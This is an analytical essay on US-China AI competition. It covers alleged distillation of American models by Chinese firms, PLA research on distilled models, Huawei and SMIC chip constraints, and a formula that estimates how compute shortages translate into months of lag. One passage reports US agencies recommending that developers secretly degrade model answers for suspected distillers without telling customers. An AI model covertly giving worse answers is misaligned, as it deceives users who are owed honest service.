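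Anthropic has an interest in the accusation because it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls. But it says it traced some of the traffic to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's attempt while it was still under way, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

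On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They wrote that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models and DeepSeek a dozen, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

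The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of distilled data. If they are right, DeepSeek's published figures also understate the computing power behind its models, because some of the computation ran on American chips.

The agencies advised American developers to make copying less useful by subtly altering their models' answers when they suspect distillation, without telling the customer. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know.

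### The denials and the case of Kimi K3

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, according to Shepard (2026) in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*.

Moonshot had already denied a more specific charge, made in July by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, that it had distilled Fable to develop its new model, Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI researchers also found the charge unsupported.

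The dates make it unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3, though Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training. It more plausibly used answers from an older Claude model. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the American research group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Training on Claude's answers can cause this, as can training on ordinary web pages that quote Claude, so the finding alone doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled Claude. But together with the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, it makes a flat denial hard to believe.

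China's commerce ministry said on July 27 that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Fortune reports at least one such case, in which the American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model it released in July. But Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models for others to use, while Anthropic keeps Claude closed and forbids this kind of training without permission.

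In talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. China's government encourages distillation in general to make AI cheap enough for factories, but Reuters found no document in which it told companies to distill American models.

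### Military research based on American models

Some of the researchers who trained models on answers from American models work for or with the PLA. Cheung's study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, covered more than 60 Chinese papers. Reuters checked them and found about two dozen more military-linked cases, for a total of over 80 papers and patents, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. The two studies therefore share most of their evidence, so Reuters' larger total only partly confirms Cheung's. Some of the papers also cover distilling Chinese models or ways to attack and protect models.

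| Researchers | Teacher model | Task of the smaller model | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Summarizing software code | Experiment |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Step-by-step reasoning | Experiment |
| North University of China | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Sorting text from social media | Experiment, with a proposed use in monitoring |
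| National University of Defense Technology | None reported | Analyzing video aboard drones | Test on live video |
| Academy of Military Sciences | None reported | Recognizing targets | Simulated operations at sea |

Unit 96941's paper shows why a military would want a distilled model even if it could use the original. The researchers could not give classified code to a commercial service, so they had GPT-3.5 summarize other code and trained a small model on the summaries. They could then run that model inside military networks. They found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. But summarizing code is a narrow task, and the small model may not match GPT-3.5 at others.

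The American models in these papers are weak by current standards. OpenAI released InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 in 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in a family released in early 2024. The PLA can now download much better Chinese models, so it would gain little by distilling these older American models again. Cheung replies that Chinese journals publish work one to two years after researchers do it, so the papers show the least that the PLA can do. Secret projects would not appear in them. Cheung is right that the PLA may be able to do more than the papers show, but they contain no evidence that it has distilled a frontier model.

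The two projects that came closest to battlefield conditions involve image recognition, and Reuters does not report an American teacher model for either. The researchers used distillation to shrink a model to fit on small equipment. The drone system could keep analyzing video after losing its communication link, which a large model in a distant data center could not do. Closing American accounts would not affect this kind of work if the teacher model is Chinese.

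Cheung writes that distilled models are already used, or proposed for use, in surveillance and in military and cyber operations. But the examples known to be distilled from American models are all research papers, and none documents a system in regular military service. PLA researchers also worry about others copying Chinese models. In January 2026, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University proposed ways to hide the information that a model's answers reveal.

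### Models that anyone can download

Customer checks don't limit access to an open-weight model, because people can download it without the developer knowing who they are. Nobody can recall the model once it has been downloaded. A PLA unit can run it on a computer with no internet connection and train it further on secret material. The unit can also distill it more thoroughly than a closed model, because anyone with the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word.

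Chinese developers depended on American open-weight models a few years ago. A model from the start-up 01.AI that topped a ranking of open systems in November 2023 was built partly on Meta's LLaMA, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers mostly turned to Meta's models. Washington could then have pressed Meta to stop publishing its weights. Within a year, though, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models that ranked among the world's best, and Washington has much less influence over those companies. Many PLA tenders now specify DeepSeek's models.

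Keeping the PLA away from closed American models can therefore deny it only the capabilities that the best open-weight models lack. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Even a perfect ban on Chinese users would set the PLA back by well under a year on average, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their models and don't fall further behind. The delay could be longer for particular skills, such as hacking, if American companies stay further ahead in them.

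Chips still matter for the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish on July 27, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight H200s has about 1.13 terabytes of memory, and the 16 H100s that a PLA laboratory tried to buy in 2025 have 1.28 terabytes, so neither could hold the model. Ji and Pedone quote an analyst who says K3 needs racks of Blackwell chips to run well. The Insider reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new users within days of the launch because it was short of computing power. A military unit with one such server would have to use a smaller model, perhaps one distilled from K3.

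### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources have a stake in their answers. If the official is right, China's progress is weak evidence against export controls, while the developers would prefer credit for their own work.

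Anthropic takes a similar position to the official's, arguing that China's advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models and that it is a mistake to see those advances as proof that export controls have failed. The growth in the reported exchanges, and how quickly MiniMax moved to a newer Claude, suggest that the companies found distillation valuable, but neither shows how much worse their models would have been without it. Just Security, which favors sanctions on the companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain.

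Independent writers on AI mostly think officials exaggerate how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Beren (2026) considers it helpful for getting a model started on reasoning but far from the main driver of that progress. Even Cheung, who wants the United States to act against distillation, calls its role important but "not decisive".

Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, gives the most detailed reasons for doubt. A teacher model's answers help most at the start, when a model is first trained in a field where American developers are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, where it learns mainly from its own attempts. The developer needs its own or rented chips to generate those attempts. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement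 learning contributes more to the final result. He is not a neutral source, since he has worked on open models that relied on other models' answers, but his account of the training process fits what Chinese developers have published.

The official and the skeptics may also be answering different questions. Distillation could explain much of how quickly Chinese companies match a new skill in American models, such as operating software tools, without explaining much of their own models' general ability. On the present evidence, that seems more likely than the official's broader claim, because the base models took large training runs and copying alone could not have produced them.

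According to the technology blog Interconnected, Chinese AI developers would face a temporary setback if American companies stopped distillation completely. Independent developers would suffer more than large companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. The independents include Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the setback could also have some effect on the PLA through the models it downloads.

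Lambert doubts that anyone can stop distillation completely and thinks restricting chip sales would do far more. Anthropic also argues that chip controls limit distillation, since the companies need advanced chips to train a better model on millions of answers. Just Security proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would consider sanctions and the Entity List for companies that steal intellectual property, according to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. A listing would hurt these developers only as far as they still depend on American chips.

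## How fast China can replace foreign chips

American restrictions matter less as China learns to make its own AI chips, and Huawei, China's main supplier, is increasing production quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put output of Huawei's Ascend chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI forecast 1.5 million for the year. But an Ascend is much weaker than a current Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimated that the 1.5 million would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expected from Nvidia.

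Engineers design an AI chip, then a factory prints many copies of its circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant joins the dies to memory, and programmers write the software that developers need to use the chip. China can do all of this, but for several steps it relies on foreign machines or parts, or cannot produce enough.

### Printing without EUV machines

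Manufacturing is a bigger obstacle for China than chip design. Gregory Allen judged in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* that the Chinese designers Biren and Cambricon were perhaps only a year behind Nvidia before the October 2022 controls. Since then, Chinese designers have had to limit their designs to what Chinese factories can make. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

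SMIC prints circuits with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is about 14 times that of EUV light. To make features too fine for one exposure, it splits the pattern into several and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so costs and defects increase. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the process that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, which found that SMIC is still making its circuits denser but that the chip is much less efficient than foreign ones.

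China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese factories to have such machines until after 2030.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, has not yet mastered immersion lithography, the generation before EUV. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. The company announced one in 2023, but no factory has put it to use, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Its simpler "dry" machines work in Chinese factories and have helped produce more than 10 million wafers, the company says in *SMIC's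 Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

China therefore still needs foreign machines. According to CSIS, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands account for nearly 90 percent of world sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, and all three restrict sales to China. But the restrictions allow some sales of older equipment. ASML still sells some DUV machines there and expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. AI Frontiers reported that, as of July 2025, foreign suppliers could still ship certain tools and materials to the factories that make Huawei's AI chips.

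### Defects and a shortage of factory capacity

The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it falls quickly as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, a factory gets a 70 percent yield from dies of 137 square millimeters, the size of a Huawei phone processor. A die twice that size works only if both halves are free of defects, so its yield would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. The yield would be 12 percent for a die of 800 square millimeters, which is close to the largest that lithography machines can print.

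Huawei has responded by shrinking its dies. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the example's defect density, the yield would rise from 18 to 35 percent, but each die holds fewer circuits. According to Heffernan, CNAS put SMIC's actual yield on its 7-nanometer process at 26 percent in September 2026, against 90 percent at TSMC.

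Many companies are competing for the working dies. SMIC is the only Chinese manufacturer that mass-produces chips of this class, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes its limited capacity as a more immediate problem than chip design. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and could not fully meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028.

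### Two million dies from Taiwan

Huawei avoided these problems for a time by having its dies made in Taiwan. According to AI Frontiers, a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million of these dies from TSMC until 2024. Epoch AI identifies the company as Sophgo and values the wafers it bought at about $500 million.

Huawei uses one such die in each Ascend 910B and two in each 910C. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese-made computing power includes about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which contain 1.9 million dies in total. The dies from Taiwan would have been enough for all of them. The share that actually came from Taiwan is unknown, because SMIC was also making dies for Huawei and some of the Taiwanese dies must have been faulty. But these two chips account for 78 percent of ChinaTalk's 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents, so the total greatly overstates what China could have made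 alone.

The Taiwanese dies may also explain why estimates of Huawei's output differ so much. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of SemiAnalysis's estimate.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit for now. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token it generates, so a processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

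| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that China can make in volume |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese HBM. The 950PR, which makes up half of the total, has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation but needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because they come from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

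SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. According to Heffernan, CXMT has also begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the type of HBM Nvidia uses in its Blackwell chips.

Even with this expansion, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output, if it had only Chinese HBM. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to Huawei would raise that to 11 percent, but would cost more than $40 billion. By then HBM would no longer be the only major limit, because Nvidia's chips would perform nine times as much computation per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's.

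In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China would still be far behind, but Huawei would be adding more than four times as much computing power in one year as all Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. China could fall further behind the United States and still have far more computing power than its armed forces need.

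Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested a deliberately generous case in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Huawei did make about that many, though largely with foreign dies and memory. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has also moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. But an earlier launch will add little to total output if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is still scarce.

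### Stacking dies and linking weak chips

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, although SMIC's circuits will become only about 20 percent denser. Most of the gain therefore has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, and Huawei is betting that they can eventually bond one processor die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding.

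Stacking makes the yield problem worse, since both dies have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone-sized dies would work, but only 1 or 2 percent of those made from two 800-square-millimeter dies. Heat is also a much bigger problem in an AI chip, which uses hundreds of watts, than in a phone processor, which uses about 10. Huawei is starting with phones and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made from denser dies in 2028.

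Epoch AI found that export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond these dies, though they do cover some of the equipment needed to stack three or more layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking many of them. Nvidia connects 72 chips at full speed in a rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384, and a new system is due to connect 8,192. At that size, data moving between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that weak chips must exchange data more often because each holds less of the model. In a large training run, a slow network can leave chips waiting for one another or even stop the model from learning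 properly.

### Software and DeepSeek's move to Huawei

Most AI developers program with CUDA, Nvidia's software, which engineers have improved over many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is harder to use and less reliable. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

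By late 2026, DeepSeek was at least running a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. On December 1, it published the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950 and said the system was already handling large amounts of user traffic, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Other companies can now copy this software instead of writing their own.

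DeepSeek's figures also show how far Huawei's chips still lag. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* compares the Ascend with an unnamed competing chip in the same disclosure. Users waited a median of 277 milliseconds for the first part of an answer on the Ascend and 205 on the other chip, a difference few people would notice. But at the same prices, each Ascend brought in only about 37 percent as much revenue per hour because it served fewer requests. DeepSeek did not publish what the chips or their electricity cost, so the Ascend might still be the cheaper choice.

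Training on Chinese chips is harder but possible. Bresnick notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has done it. DeepSeek and Huawei released new programming tools for the Ascend in September, and Huawei expects developers to use its systems widely for training in 2027, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). China can probably catch up fastest in software, because software needs no foreign machines and improves as more developers use it.

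### What satellite images show at Horinger

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates the site's computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the chips could draw, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The largest American site has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so Horinger has about 7 percent as much capacity.

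Electricity explains only part of the difference. Colossus 2 has five to six times as much electricity for its computers as Horinger but nearly 14 times as much computing power, because its Nvidia chips do about 2.5 times as much work per megawatt. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 is due to have 1.8 million in early 2027.

China has plenty of power and can build data centers quickly. In Ulanqab, a data center hub in Inner Mongolia, electricity costs less than half as much as in Beijing, and builders typically finish a center in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but it doesn't help a company that can't get enough of them.

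### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that chip bans help Chinese chipmakers. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, makes the fullest case. It argues that the bans give Chinese companies a stronger reason to replace American suppliers and a larger market in which to do it. This would make the controls counterproductive only if Beijing would have tried less hard without them, the extra demand produced more or better chips, and the gain outweighed the computing power that China loses in the meantime.

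Beijing was trying hard to replace foreign chips long before the controls. According to CSIS, it announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to replace imported chips with Chinese ones in key industries. American pressure may have added to the effort. The state's main chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to ITIF. But the AI boom would also have been a reason to spend more.

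Beijing also protects Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington does. Bresnick reports that it has told data centers to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers and chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. New data centers with state funding may use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters reporting cited by Heffernan, and data centers that choose Chinese chips can get lower taxes and cheaper power and water. Along with the limits on H200 imports, these measures would keep much of the market for Huawei even if Washington dropped all its chip controls. Some of the measures may be a response to American restrictions, but Bresnick argues that relaxing those restrictions now would not change Beijing's mind, since Washington could reimpose them at any time.

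The controls have almost certainly increased demand for Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware credits them with most of SMIC's recovery since the first quarter of 2023, when it was using only 68 percent of its capacity. That is probably too much credit, because the main controls had already been in place for several months by then, and SMIC's co-chief executive said that the latest surge came mostly from chips such as power-management parts, which are not AI processors. SMIC can't make many more advanced dies to meet the extra demand, so for now that demand mostly raises its prices, although the profits can pay for future factories.

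Much of what looked like China rapidly replacing foreign chips was Huawei getting around American export controls. ITIF's main example of replacement is Huawei, which it says moved production of its Ascend chips from Taiwan to mainland China after the restrictions. But Epoch AI notes that a teardown later found Korean memory and dies made by Taiwan's TSMC in the Ascend 910C.

Restrictions on chipmaking machines hinder substitution much more directly. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues in AI Frontiers that if SMIC had received its first EUV machine in 2019, it would have bought many more with state support and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Western companies would then have invested less, expecting SMIC to drive down their profits. Miller may be too confident about SMIC, since Samsung and Intel have EUV machines and still trail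 TSMC. But SMIC would at least have avoided much of the repeated printing that now raises its costs and lowers its yield. ITIF supports the controls on EUV and other advanced machines and objects only to the controls on chips.

American chips would also take years to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that receiving 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed a bill to limit how much computing power American sales add. It would allow only chips up to 10 percent better than the best China can make at scale, ChinaTalk reports.

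The speed-up argument is most convincing for software. DeepSeek had less reason to make Ascends work well while it could easily buy Nvidia chips. For manufacturing, the evidence is against it as long as China can't get the machines it needs. If the controls on machines weakened and those on chips stayed, SMIC could make more chips to meet the extra demand, and ITIF would have a much stronger case.

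### How few chips the PLA would need

China's military could have enough chips even if the country as a whole has a shortage. One percent of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents would be about 9,000. The largest cluster in the PLA procurement records, at the National University of Defense Technology, probably had about a thousand advanced chips, and most requests were for a server or two. Nine thousand would also be enough to process as many tokens a day as American forces did at the peak of the Iran war, which by a rough estimate would take several thousand H100s.

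The result holds without the dies from Taiwan or the foreign memory. The 240,000 Ascend 950DTs that Huawei can make in 2026 with Chinese HBM are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. The PLA would need less than 8 percent of them to get the equivalent of 9,000 H100s. These chips could also run the best open-weight models. Sixteen of the 96-gigabyte version have about 1.5 terabytes of memory, just enough for a four-bit version of Kimi K3.

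Beijing can give the PLA priority for chips. It partly owns SMIC, which in 2025 used only a small share of its capacity for Ascends because phone processors were more profitable. SemiAnalysis warned that "this can change quickly". Chinese officials already steer the supply of chips. They have told AI developers to run finished models on Chinese chips, Bresnick reports, and have considered reserving H200s for advanced research.

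There is no public evidence that the PLA gets such priority now. If military laboratories could easily get good Ascends, they would have less reason to seek Nvidia chips through obscure dealers. But they may prefer Nvidia's software, or the universities and small units in the records may rank too low to get priority. Priority would also take time to help, because engineers would have to adapt programs written for Nvidia chips.

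Civilian companies would hardly notice losing 9,000 H100-equivalents. They would face a serious loss if the PLA gave AI agents to three million people, which could take 25,000 to 250,000 H100s. The higher figure is about three times Horinger's capacity. Developers would then have fewer chips for experiments and training, and companies would have to turn away users, as Moonshot did after launching Kimi K3. Fewer civilian developers would also find and fix faults in Huawei's software.

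These losses would eventually hurt the PLA too, since it adopts its best language models from civilian companies. With the chips it had taken, it could run existing models for more of its units, but it would probably have to wait longer for better models.

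## How a shortage of computing power turns into a delay

How long China has to wait for better models depends on what its developers cannot do without more chips. A simple formula converts a chip shortage into months of delay, and we can check the result against several groups' measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models.

### What developers use chips for

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns language and general knowledge from enormous amounts of text. In post-training, the developer improves particular skills, often through reinforcement learning. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67 percent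 to a projected 7 percent.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on rented chips to have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If the SemiAnalysis estimate is right, post-training should suffer as well. Chinese developers can partly offset this by training on American models' answers, but Chan thinks American efforts to prevent such training will also slow them, and sooner than the limits on rented chips will.

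Researchers also need chips for experiments, because they find better methods by testing many ideas, most of which fail. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and confirm. Qian reports that the chip shortage leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas. So a country short of chips will probably discover fewer methods of its own, though it can still use those others publish.

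Running finished models for users takes even more chips. A company with an eighth of the chips can serve about an eighth as many users with the same model.

### A formula for the lag

Better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power. Researchers therefore often measure effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a developer uses four times as much computing power as a year earlier, and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

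Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, and a follower always has a share *r* of it. Suppose also that both use the same methods, and that equal effective compute produces equally good models. After *t* years, the follower's effective compute has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. It reaches the leader's old level when this growth has made up for the smaller share, which happens when *g* to the power *t* equals 1/*r*. Taking natural logarithms gives the lag:

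*t* = ln(1/*r*) / ln(*g*)

If *r* is 1/8 and *g* is 12, for example, the follower trails by ln 8 / ln 12, or about 0.84 years (ten months).

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the follower's share, even a large cut in that share adds little to the lag. Halving the share from 1/8 to 1/16 adds 3.3 months, and halving it again adds another 3.3. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad made up about 36 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Losing all of them would add only about two months if the loss fell evenly on every developer.

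A follower whose chip supply does not grow can reach a fixed capability, such as a model good enough to plan air operations, only through better methods. If those methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, the follower makes up an eightfold shortage in ln(8)/ln(3), or about 1.9 years.

In both cases, the shortage only delays any given capability. But in the first example the follower is still ten months behind in 2035, because the leader keeps advancing. The gap lasts as long as the shortage does, and shrinks only if the follower's compute rises relative to the leader's. With half the leader's effective compute, the follower would trail by 3.3 months.

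Better software lets developers reach a fixed capability with weaker chips. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) showed in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Tencent saved computing power by using only part of the model for each token and by doing many calculations with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. But American developers can use the same methods on more and better chips, so the methods do not close the gap at the frontier. This weakens the argument that better software makes chip controls futile.

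### The answer with current growth rates

Published estimates of efficiency gains are close to the threefold rate assumed above. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated about threefold from the falling price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence for the threefold rate than it appears, because the first estimate is for training models and the last is for running them.

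The supply of chips is growing about as fast. World AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, which means it grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The leading developers are expanding faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on computing power is growing by a factor of four each year at Anthropic and three at OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect measure, since it also pays for serving customers and a dollar buys more computing power each year.

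China's share of computing power depends on which chips one counts. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use about a sixth as much computing power as the rest of the world, including smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes those chips and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total, while five American companies owned more than 70 percent.

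| Growth per year | *g* | Lag if *r* = 1/6 | Lag if *r* = 1/8 | Lag if *r* = 1/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 2.5 times, methods 2.8 times | 7.1 | 11 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| Chips 4 times, methods 3 times (the illustration) | 12 | 9 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| Chips 4 times, methods 4 times | 16 | 8 months | 9 months | 11 months |

The same shortage of computing power causes a longer delay when AI progress is slower. When progress is fast, the leader passed the follower's current level more recently, so the follower is fewer months behind. The follower is still no closer in ability, because it has the same fraction of the leader's effective compute.

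For a fixed capability, the published rates of progress give a wider range of delays. An eightfold shortage disappears in two years if the computing power needed halves every eight months, and in 18 months if methods improve fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, finds much faster progress. It covers only models that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. Depending on the averaging method, the compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year. At those rates, developers would make up an eightfold shortage in nine or six months.

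MIRI's figures may fit followers better than leaders, because followers can learn from the answers of models that already have the abilities they are trying to reach. Either way, the gain over several years is large. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

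A shortage therefore protects the United States for a few years at most against the PLA putting today's best models to a particular use. But if the PLA needs to keep matching the best American systems as they improve, the shortage hurts the PLA for as long as the shortage lasts.

### What the formula leaves out

Chinese developers shorten the real lag by using methods that Americans publish and by training their models on the answers of American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If so, American developers could lengthen the lag by protecting their models better, even without a change in China's chip supply.

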